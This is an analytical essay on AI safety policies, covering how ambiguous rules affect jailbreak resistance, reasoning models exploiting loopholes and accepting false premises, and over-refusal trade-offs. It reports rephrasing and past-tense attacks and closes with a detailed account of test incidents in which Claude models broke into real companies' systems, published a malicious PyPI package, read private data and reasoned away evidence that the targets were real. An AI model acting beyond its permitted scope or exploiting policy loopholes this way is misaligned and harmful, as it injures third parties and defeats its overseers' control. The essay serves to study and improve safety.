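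One disagreement concerned a user who asked how a bank's loan algorithm works. The model said it had no access to any real bank's algorithm and described a simplified example. Claude 4 Sonnet judged this acceptable because the example was educational, while o3 judged it to be financial advice without the necessary disclaimer. The policy text given to both judges did not make clear whether a teaching example counts as advice.

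In other cases the Model Spec seemed to rule out every answer. One of its principles was to assume that users have good intentions, while others restricted risky information, so for some requests both helping and refusing would break a principle. When the five OpenAI models gave very different answers to a request, the judges found that all five had broken the Model Spec 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the answers were similar. Some of the requests where all five failed may have no answer that complies.

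The researchers built these requests to force a conflict, so ordinary conversations would produce much less disagreement. They also did not vary how long the judges thought, and more thinking might remove some of the disagreement, as it removed some errors in the test with GPT-5.5. Still, three capable models given the full policy disagreed on many of the cases.

A deployed model often has to rely on what it learned in training, without the policy text. Mittal tested how well models know the policies they learned this way. She asked four models to state their own rules for each of the 45 SORRY-Bench categories, sorted the rules into types, such as "always refuse" or "refuse unless certain conditions hold", and checked whether the models followed them. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five categories.

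The only reasoning model in the group, o4-mini, followed its stated rules 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 55% for the others. But for 13 of the 45 categories it gave no rule that Mittal could test, in some cases because it declined to describe its policy. It was also less consistent when the wording changed, refusing 94% of the original harmful requests and 75% of the rephrased or translated versions.

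This audit measures only models' statements about themselves, which may not determine their behaviour. A model that refuses to describe its policy may still have a consistent one. Mittal counted requests blocked by a cloud provider's filter as refusals by the model, which may have raised some scores. The sample also includes only one reasoning model, o4-mini, so the difference between it and the others may have nothing to do with reasoning.

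Developers can settle what the policy leaves open without any extra thinking by the model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is not a reasoning model, on a mixture of refusals of past-tense requests and ordinary conversations. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the success rate of the past-tense attack fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. With refusals at 2% of the mixture, the attack still worked 24% of the time, and the model refused only 6% of the harmless requests. Somebody has to choose between these results, either through training examples or by adding a rule to the policy.

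### Could more thinking make loopholes easier to find?

A model that reasons well about a vague rule may also be good at finding a reading that permits what it is already inclined to do. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested this by giving models a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous request. In one setting, the model had instructions to keep as many objects as possible while complying with the user, who asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

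In another setting, a game rule combined "and" with "or" in a way that allowed two meanings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out both meanings in its reasoning and argued for the one that gave it more points. Seeing the ambiguity more clearly did not make the model more likely to choose the meaning the other side intended.

The study gives better evidence about stronger models than about longer thinking. Several small models that had learned to write long reasoning from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mostly did not exploit the loopholes. The tests also did not involve a safety policy. The researchers gave the models a selfish goal, whereas a deployed model facing a grey-area request has at most a trained tendency to be helpful.

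*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for finding harmful steps in reasoning traces, has a category called intent rationalization, in which a model settles on a generous view of who is asking and uses it to justify complying. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed a related pattern in successful jailbreaks of o1. In the reasoning summary, the model acknowledged that the request might be harmful, then answered anyway because the question was about history. More thinking does not always lead a model to consider other interpretations either. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that thinking models often considered only one interpretation on one set of ambiguous questions.

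The attacker can use extra compute too, and may gain more from it than the defender. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes, and had a model look for profitable strategies that followed the rules. After training by trial and error, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes. The untrained model's results are more relevant here. Its first strategy in each setting matched 34% of the loopholes on average, and all of its samples together matched 54%, so more search found more loopholes without any change to the model.

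This search consisted of many separate attempts rather than one long line of thought, and regulations differ from safety policies. Still, it fits the results of the OpenAI study, where the attacker was itself a reasoning model with up to 25 tries. The attacker needs to find only one gap in the policy, and the defender's thinking about a single request doesn't close any gaps.

### Did the attacker really succeed?

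Zaremba and colleagues attribute the flat curve to a mismatch between the StrongREJECT grader and the models' policies, not to a robustness failure. On this view, the models applied the policy correctly to the reworded question, and the grader enforced a different rule.

Much of the evidence supports them. The plagiarism answer looks harmless, and three graders gave success rates for o1-mini that differed by as much as 34 points. A similar problem occurs outside safety. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found that 7 of the 50 tasks in an airline customer service benchmark depended on points that the airline's policy left open. For example, the policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets but lets any customer upgrade, and it does not state whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight. The benchmark accepted only one answer to each task.

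GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5% of its runs on the other tasks and in 32.1% on these seven. Two models that did worse on the other tasks scored only about five percentage points lower on the seven. If the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model should not have lost the most, so Cao concludes that GPT-5 often chose a defensible reading that the benchmark's designers had not chosen. The figure for GPT-5 comes from only 28 runs. But when the maintainers later revised the benchmark, they resolved two tasks in opposite ways even though both depend on the same clause, which suggests that the policy didn't provide an answer.

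The mismatch can't explain all of the counted successes. Zaremba and colleagues examined samples and published examples, but did not report how many of those successes were permitted answers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that o1 models sometimes gave more detail in their historical answers than they should have. The human red-teaming, in which experts judged answers against the policy, comes closest to a corrected measurement. In it, o1-preview became about twice as hard to break at the highest level of compute, but it should have become almost impossible to break if the grader's mistakes were the whole problem.

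The flat curve also matters in practice because developers care whether an attacker gets useful help, as well as whether the model follows the policy. If the answer to a reworded question helps with the original harmful task, the attacker has gained something even though the model followed the policy. The fault then lies with the policy or with the information available to the model, and more computation would fix neither.

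### Ambiguity, or a decision made early?

Neither research group showed that ambiguity causes the flat curves. The tests on harmful requests also differ from the others in how the researchers graded answers and whether the prompt stated the rule. A model that decided at the start of its reasoning would also produce a flat curve, even on clear requests. Ri and colleagues found such early decisions in open models, and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that reasoning about plainly harmful requests often works like a "rubber-stamp".

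Early decisions by the models don't explain the OpenAI results well. The same two models did better with more thinking against known jailbreaks and on unambiguous rules, so their decisions were not generally fixed at the start. They may have decided early only on certain topics, but ambiguity in the safety policy is a simpler explanation.

For the open models that Wu and colleagues tested, the two explanations are about equally plausible. They did not compare clear and unclear harmful requests. Their method may also favour a flat result, because budget forcing makes a model keep reasoning after it has tried to stop, when it may already have settled on an answer.

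To separate the explanations, researchers could write the full rule for each harmful category into the prompt, as Wu and colleagues did for planted instructions, keep only requests on which human judges agree when applying that rule, and then raise the thinking budget. If the models refused more of these requests as the budget grew, the missing or unclear rule would have been the obstacle. If the refusal rate stayed flat, the models were probably not using their extra thinking to apply the rule.

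Running each request several times could provide a second check. Cao found that models' results varied 1.6 times as much from run to run on the airline tasks with an open question as on the rest. If ambiguity flattens the curve for harmful requests, the requests a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses should mostly be the ones human judges disagree on.

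## Can the policy be written so that fewer gaps remain?

If extra thinking does little against reworded requests because the rules are unclear, the developer can try to clarify them. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) distinguish ambiguity that enters when someone writes a rule from ambiguity that appears when someone applies it to a particular case.

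The question about door locks involves both. A policy that forbids help with break-ins and allows advice on home security, without ranking the two, has a drafting fault. The developer can fix it by giving the ban priority. The model must still decide whether a general description of weak locks counts as help with break-ins, and it will have to decide again when the request is slightly different.

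He and colleagues show the second kind of ambiguity with a scenario in which GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. A passenger had told GPT-4 that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety. Told later that time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement risked doing more harm than good. The laws had not changed, but "harm" covers both infection and imprisonment.

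### Rewriting the rule

To measure ambiguity, He and colleagues ask a panel of "reasonable interpreters" whether a conversation complies with a rule, and compute the entropy of their verdicts:

D = − Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of twelve dissents, D is 0.41.

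One study adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. Five open models then judged conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots, against those rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses should show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, at least one judge disagreed on more than 85% of them.

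Their first remedy imitates a government agency clarifying a vague statute. To simulate twelve interpreters, the researchers had one judge model read each rule in twelve ways, based on principles American courts use to interpret laws. They gave a smaller model a rule and three conversations on which the readings conflicted, and it wrote ten new versions of the rule. The software kept the version that caused the least disagreement on a separate set of conversations, then repeated the process until the improvement became negligible, for at most ten rounds. As an alternative, the researchers trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement between readings and for staying close to the original wording.

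They applied this to the five rules that had divided the twelve readings most, and tested the results on 5,000 new conversations.

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Best revision | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | Do not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family, property | Respect | Do not infringe | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
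| Threats to humanity | Minimize | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimize | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For threats to humanity, the original score is equivalent to one dissenter among twelve in every conversation, and the revised score to one dissenter among twelve in about every twelfth conversation.

Much of the gain seems to have come from turning a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite, as three of the five revisions did. For example, a soup recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it meets a duty to oppose torture, but it plainly meets a ban on promoting it. The change also weakens the rule, since a neutral description of torture now passes. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen revisions with the originals saw no substantial shift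 in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments need not match what the rule's author intended. They also tested the rules on ordinary conversations, and no attacker searched for wordings that would split the panel over the new rules.

### Constraining how the rule is read

He and colleagues' second remedy is to tell each judge model how to read the text, without changing it. A "narrow" instruction tells the model to keep to the literal words, as textualist judges do, and a "broad" one tells it to consider the rule's purpose. Ten others follow more specific legal principles. They tested the five judge models with each of the twelve instructions, and with no instruction, on the five rules on which the models had disagreed most.

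The judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Many instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Without instructions, all five models tended to read the rules broadly, though for some rules most of them preferred narrow readings.

Restricting the permitted readings can raise disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that it can only lower it. If eleven of twelve readings lead to one verdict and the twelfth to the other, a restriction to the twelfth and one of the rest raises D from 0.41 to 1. A developer would therefore have to test each instruction on each rule. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites another study in which different systems applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. That study concluded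 that nobody can evaluate principles separately from whoever interprets them.

### Can drafting ever finish the job?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that no drafting removes every borderline case. General words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". A rule that bans vehicles from a park covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric car. According to Hart, such cases remain because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully formed their own aims until an unexpected case makes them choose, here between a quiet park and the children's pleasure. He called this the open texture of rules.

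*Metis AI* (2026) extends the idea to tasks in which an AI system must apply rules and values. It adds Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a community's continuing practice, not the text of a rule, determines what the rule means in a new case. If so, a model can't work out what its policy means in a new case just by reasoning about the text.

Open texture implies that no finite policy will decide every future request, but people can still close a particular gap once they notice it, as the park authority can by ruling on the electric car. Open texture also sets no minimum size for the doubtful area, and some rules have far more doubtful cases than others, as the 56 rules show. Even within the doubtful area, parts of a decision can have firm rules. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which is about legal AI, points out that when a court weighs rights against each other, there may be no single correct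 result, but a reader can still check whether the court discussed every right affected. A safety policy could likewise list what a model must consider before it answers a dual-use question.

The remaining gaps do more harm than gaps in ordinary law because an attacker searches for them. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 50% chance per try succeeded within five tries 97% of the time. If the developer closes half the gaps and the chance falls to 25%, five tries still succeed 76% of the time, and 25 tries almost always do. To keep an attacker with 25 tries below a 10% chance of success, the developer would have to reduce the chance per try to about 0.4%.

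A developer can formally close every gap with a default, such as refusing whenever the policy does not clearly permit an answer, although people may still disagree about what is clear. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested this kind of prompt by writing each system prompt at three levels of clarity: a vague priority, explicit conditions, and explicit conditions plus a default for uncertain cases. Clearer prompts made the models more willing to refuse but did not reliably make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so some of the extra refusals went to honest users. Clearer prompts might help more with requests whose status is doubtful. The test mostly left these out, because the requests behind this result came from benchmarks that labeled them safe or unsafe.

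Hart and the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed about what a judge does in the doubtful area, which bears on whether more thinking can help a model there. Hart believed the judge has discretion and in effect makes new law. If he is right, a model cannot discover the answer, and someone with authority has to choose it. Dworkin believed the principles behind the rules usually point to a right answer, which a good enough judge could work out. If he is right, a model that reasoned well about the purposes of its policy might gain from more time.

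*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on Dworkin to propose a middle course, in which people from varied backgrounds decide a set of cases and the model learns from both the principles and those decisions. The decisions would serve as precedent and supply some of the practice that Wittgenstein thought a rule needs.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe completions, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, change what the policy judges. Models such as o3 had learned to judge whether a request sought help with wrongdoing, so their answers depended on how it was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example in which o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same details, although a full answer to either would have been equally useful to someone planning harm.

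The newer policy's test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but detailed or targeted guidance is not. Intent still counts when it is plain, so a user who says they want to do harm gets a refusal even if the information is harmless.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to reason about the policy and to choose between a full answer, a limited high-level answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, it earns a reward for each answer:

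reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A fully unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it is unhelpful. A partial answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, but an answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety earns 0.7. The formula can therefore reward a slight breach more than a fully safe partial answer. Whether it does depends largely on how harshly the safety score penalises borderline cases.

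OpenAI evaluated the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 made the 9-point gain on dual-use requests, and its unsafe answers were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared answers about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3 in 32%. A comparison of two models that differed only in safety training is better evidence. Their safety ratings were 90% and 87%, and the model trained on safe completions was more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. In this test, the method most clearly benefited honest users, who got more help with no measured loss of safety. On plainly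 malicious requests about illicit acts, the model trained on safe completions had a slightly worse safety score, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably minor.

The prompts came from ordinary use, so none of these figures measures resistance to an attacker who adapts. Judging the answer should help against an attacker who only removes the stated purpose from a question, because a dangerous answer is dangerous with or without that purpose. But it is sometimes unclear what counts as "materially". *OpenSafeIntent* found that models sometimes gave abstract answers that were still unsafe, and sometimes failed to keep to limits while writing. An attacker may also combine several partial answers that are each acceptable on their own.

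### Stating values for cases the rules miss

A policy can also explain the purpose of its rules, so that a model can reason from that purpose in situations the rules don't cover. OpenAI moved further in this direction on 29 October 2026, when it updated its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

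OpenAI's updated Model Spec still contains rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimization as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. When asked the question about door locks, a model following this approach would consider what the user is probably trying to do and what could follow from an answer, even if no clause covers the case.

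OpenAI's new text also warns that a model following instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The same approach applies to the Model Spec's own instructions. In He and colleagues' terms, this is an interpretive constraint, because it tells the model to read for purpose without guessing.

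Broad values make behaviour harder to predict. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict. On a grey-area request, for example, faithfulness to the user favours answering, while harm minimization favours caution. Seven months earlier, OpenAI itself had argued that a model cannot work out from intelligence alone which trade-offs to make, and that specific rules make responses to similar prompts more consistent. Broad values also give a model more ways to justify what it already leans towards, as some models did with loopholes.

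Worked examples can limit this variation if they cover hard cases. OpenAI says it chooses examples near an important decision boundary. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. That is a serious weakness in a document meant to guide judgment.

It is too early to tell how much the reorganisation changes behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec and has promised to report later on new training methods. In its earlier compliance tests, the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking followed the Model Spec clearly better than GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant, and later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those tests cover the parts of the Model Spec that concern text-only interactions, not images or tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and an overall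 score is weak evidence of how models handle attacks on the gaps.

### When thinking would pay again

A clearer policy and a larger thinking budget should reinforce each other. In the earlier formula, S = (1 − u) × e + u × g, more thinking reduces only e, the error rate on requests the policy settles, while a clearer policy reduces u, the unsettled share. Suppose thinking cuts e from 40% to 5% and g is again 50%.

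| Policy | Success rate, little thinking | Success rate, much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Vague (u = 80%) | 48% | 41% |
| Clearer (u = 20%) | 42% | 14% |

With these invented numbers, neither the clearer policy nor longer thinking protects the model much without the other.

Closing gaps usually means adding exceptions and conditions, which make the policy harder to apply. On SafePyramid, a benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, the best model tested was GPT-5.5. It named exactly the rules that a conversation broke in 54.0% of cases when rules stood alone, 35.3% when rules modified one another, and 12.9% when the whole framework was new. These failures are mostly computation-limited, and extra reasoning effort helped most on the two harder levels.

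A model doesn't need to think hard about every rule. *AdaGuard* (2026) trained models to check text against written policies and to decide when to reason. Reasoning made a substantial difference on hard policies but almost none on easy ones. One version reasoned on 37% of policies and was as accurate as versions that always reasoned.

No published experiment appears to have varied both the clarity of a safety policy and the amount of thinking against an attacker who adapts. Such a test would give the same model two versions of a policy in its prompt: the original, whose clauses conflict, and a revision that ranks the clauses and includes rulings on borderline cases. It would run both versions at several thinking budgets and let the attacker search for new attacks each time, because a revised policy will look strong against attacks designed for the old one. It would also include harmless requests,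 to detect whether the model is merely refusing more.

If ambiguity was the obstacle, the attack success rate should fall much more steeply with longer thinking under the revised policy than under the original. If the revision lowers the rate equally at every thinking budget, it works without extra thinking. Experts should separately score whether an answer breaks the policy and whether it helps with the attacker's original aim. As the model thinks longer, it might break the policy less often but still give the attacker as much help as before. In that case, either the revised policy is clear but too permissive, or the model lacks a fact about the user that no wording of the policy can supply.

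## What happens when a model reasons carefully from a false premise?

A model applies its policy to the facts of a case, and it takes most of those facts from its input. If one of them is false, careful reasoning can lead the model to a wrong answer as reliably as it would have led to the right one had the fact been true.

In an earlier example, a user mentions that the doctor has doubled a patient's dose. Suppose the old dose was 5 mg a day and each tablet contains 5 mg. The model works out that the patient now needs 10 mg a day, which is two tablets a day and fourteen a week. It checks the arithmetic and correctly finds no mistake. But if no doctor changed the dose, the patient will take twice the prescribed amount.

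Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises really are true. Checking the steps can make an argument valid, but it can't make a premise true. Suppose the premise is true with probability q, and the model gets each of n steps right with probability r. If these are independent, the argument is sound with probability

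q × r^n

With q = 0.7 and ten steps, increasing r from 0.95 to 0.999 raises this from 42% to 69%. More careful steps cannot raise it above 70%.

Longer thinking gets past this limit only when the model tests the premise itself. It can do so by checking what the premise implies, since a premise that implies something false must be false. If the doubled dose exceeded what anyone can safely take, a careful model would start to doubt the story about the doctor.

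### Three kinds of premise

Whether a model can catch a false premise depends on what it can test the premise against:

- Some premises are checkable from the model's own knowledge or with a tool. A user asks which antibiotic will cure a cold. The model learned in training that antibiotics don't cure colds, and it could also look this up.
- Some premises conflict with evidence already in the input. A user asks for a reminder about a meeting on Tuesday the 14th, but the invitation pasted underneath gives the 14th as a Wednesday.
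- Some premises are uncheckable. They usually concern who someone is, what they have permission to do, or why they want something. A user writes that her mother has asked her to close the mother's bank account.

Whether a model can check a claim can depend on its tools. A chatbot can't find out what the doctor decided, but a hospital system that can open the patient's record can.

When a model accepts a checkable or contradicted falsehood, the failure is usually computation-limited, because the model had what it needed to notice the error. When the falsehood is uncheckable, the failure is usually information-limited. The evidence on checkable and contradicted falsehoods shows that models often fail to use the information they have.

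### False claims that a model could check

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether reasoning helps models challenge claims they could check from memory. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each labeled true, false or mixed. Each claim had questions at five levels, based on how strongly they assumed the claim was true. The first level was neutral, the second expressed a tentative belief, and the third took the claim for granted. The fourth asked for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth also demanded evidence and citations.

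They put these questions to six models, each with more and with less reasoning. A language model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or stayed neutral.

| Model | False claims rejected, less reasoning | False claims rejected, more reasoning | Mixed claims answered neutrally, less reasoning | Mixed claims answered neutrally, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 25.7% | 7.9% |
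| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 22.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Reasoning raised accuracy across all claims by 2 to 11 percentage points. The models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the question made the strongest demand. GPT-OSS 20B, the only model tested at three reasoning levels, gained 11 points on false claims going from no reasoning to low effort, and less than 2 more at medium effort. This fits the earlier finding that a moderate amount of thinking recovers most of what a model can recall.

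With reasoning, the models also gave fewer neutral answers, and several did worse on mixed claims, where a neutral answer is the right one. A confident, well-argued confirmation of a false belief is probably worse for a user than a vague reply.

To find out how the reasoning went wrong, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt somewhere in its trace. In most of those cases, it then made small mistakes while gathering evidence, and later steps built on those mistakes. In 43% of the answers, the model selected supporting facts and left out or misrepresented contrary ones. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

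The researchers suggest that a mistake in mathematics tends to produce a visible contradiction, which prompts a model to recheck its reasoning, whereas a mistaken fact gives a much weaker sign of error. A model that also treats the user's belief as a hint about the desired answer has little to prompt it to reconsider.

These figures probably overstate how often the models accepted a false premise. The averages include neutral questions, where a wrong answer shows ignorance rather than acceptance of a premise, and they count a neutral reply to a false claim as a failure to challenge it. At the two strongest levels, a model may write a persuasive article because the user asked for one, without accepting its claim. Readers of the article see the same false claim either way, so whether the model accepted it matters more for explaining the failure than for judging the harm.

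### Contradictions already in the input

A contradicted premise should be easier to catch, because the model doesn't need to remember anything. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 1,200 mathematics problems for *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*. One problem describes a library with 50 books and gives the share in German as both 10% and 20%. Other problems contained a false inference or a mistake in a half-finished solution. They gave each of 15 models every flawed problem twice, once alone and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors.

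Without a one-line instruction telling it what to look for, OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out the error in 4.0% of the problems. With the instruction, it did so in 74.2%. The other models showed the same pattern less strongly. Three Qwen models, tested with thinking on and off, allow a cleaner comparison. In the largest, thinking alone raised the rate from 24.7% to 35.3%. The instruction alone raised it much more, to 70.0%, and adding thinking brought it to 70.1%.

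The models reasoned at length. On the easiest problems, o3-mini wrote 3.9 times as much when the premises contained an error as when they didn't. Li and colleagues found that some reasoning models noted a conflict between premises in their reasoning traces but never mentioned it in their answers. In the library problem, a model might decide that the later figure is correct and use it to calculate an answer, without telling the user that there were two figures.

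Something similar happens when a premise is missing. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li et al., 2025) removed a necessary number from mathematics problems, so they had no answer. Reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as on the complete problems. They often noticed the gap early but kept going without committing to that judgment. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 16.5% of one set of incomplete problems, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, declined 46.9%. OpenAI's o1 declined 55.7%, so reasoning at length doesn't always make a model less likely to decline. These are early reasoning models, and newer ones may handle missing premises better.

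In both studies, the models spent their extra thinking on solving the problem as given. This helps an attacker, who chooses the question and has no reason to ask the model to check its premises. A developer could tell models to check premises in every system prompt, but models might then also object to sound requests. The detection rates were measured only on flawed problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

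### Models that attacked real companies during a test

The most serious known case of a model reasoning from a false premise was an accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported a breakout by its own models. A further search found a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

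The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of data. Each prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines online. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look.

Nobody was trying to deceive the models. They had gone through their normal safety training, but they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released models, because the tests measure what a model can do.

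Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session attacking the practice target, a fictional company, without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account. Four runs attacked the real company. The model recognised that the site was real but assumed the company was taking part in the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting its practice target to install it. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then again concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

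An unreleased research model lost its practice target when the test environment shut the machine down. It spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one company's system. Later it saw the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

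In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

### An operational failure or biased reasoning?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). On this account, the prompt misled the models, and it was arguably reasonable for them to believe they were in a simulation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified motivated reasoning and recklessness in the models, while still attributing the incidents partly to the set-up.

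By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models discounted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. It also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's statements about them.

When shown each result the model had received during the incident on its own, without the rest of the session, separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% out of context and 31% during its long deliberation.

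That gap measures more than bias. The copies had not spent hours in an exercise that was supposed to be simulated, and someone with good reason to expect a simulation should read an ambiguous result differently. But enough evidence should overcome that expectation. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 that the internet is simulated, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely if the internet is real. Each independent piece halves the odds, so after seven they are 99 to 128, and the real internet is the better guess.

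Mythos 5 avoided that conclusion by treating each sign of reality as something an elaborate simulation would include. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. This kind of reasoning keeps the odds at 99 to 1 no matter how much evidence arrives.

The researchers also replayed the sessions from particular moments after editing what the model had just seen.

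| Added to the session | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the network was real | Mythos 5 | It said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise as often as before |
| A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated way to do it |
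| A reminder of which systems were in scope | Mythos 5 | It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| A registration record showing an established business | Opus 4.7 | It still acted against the real site in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| A banner forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | The rate fell to about 23%, mostly harmless reading |
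| A note from the operator forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | The rate fell to zero |

These experiments separate two false premises that the July account treated as one. Opus 4.7 already knew its target was real but wrongly assumed it had permission. When the researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded in every replay that its actions were not permitted. The evidence about Mythos 5 is more troubling, because making the simulation less believable changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. Anthropic cautions that replays only approximate the original sessions and that other language models did most of the grading.

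A model in this position can decide whether to stop without settling whether the target is real. By the earlier decision rule, if attacking a real company is 500 times as bad as giving up on an exercise, the model should stop once the chance that the target is real exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. When researchers paused Mythos 5 while it was registering an account for the upload, it put that chance at 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and carried on, though even 1% is five times the limit.

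More reasoning did not fix the problem either. The research model reasoned about the question for 50,000 tokens and got it wrong, and it reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays. Yet when the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence, it interpreted the evidence correctly and never attacked. When they questioned it afterwards, its answers acknowledged at least some bias every time. The failure was computation-limited, but a larger budget would not have fixed it because the model needed to weigh the evidence differently.

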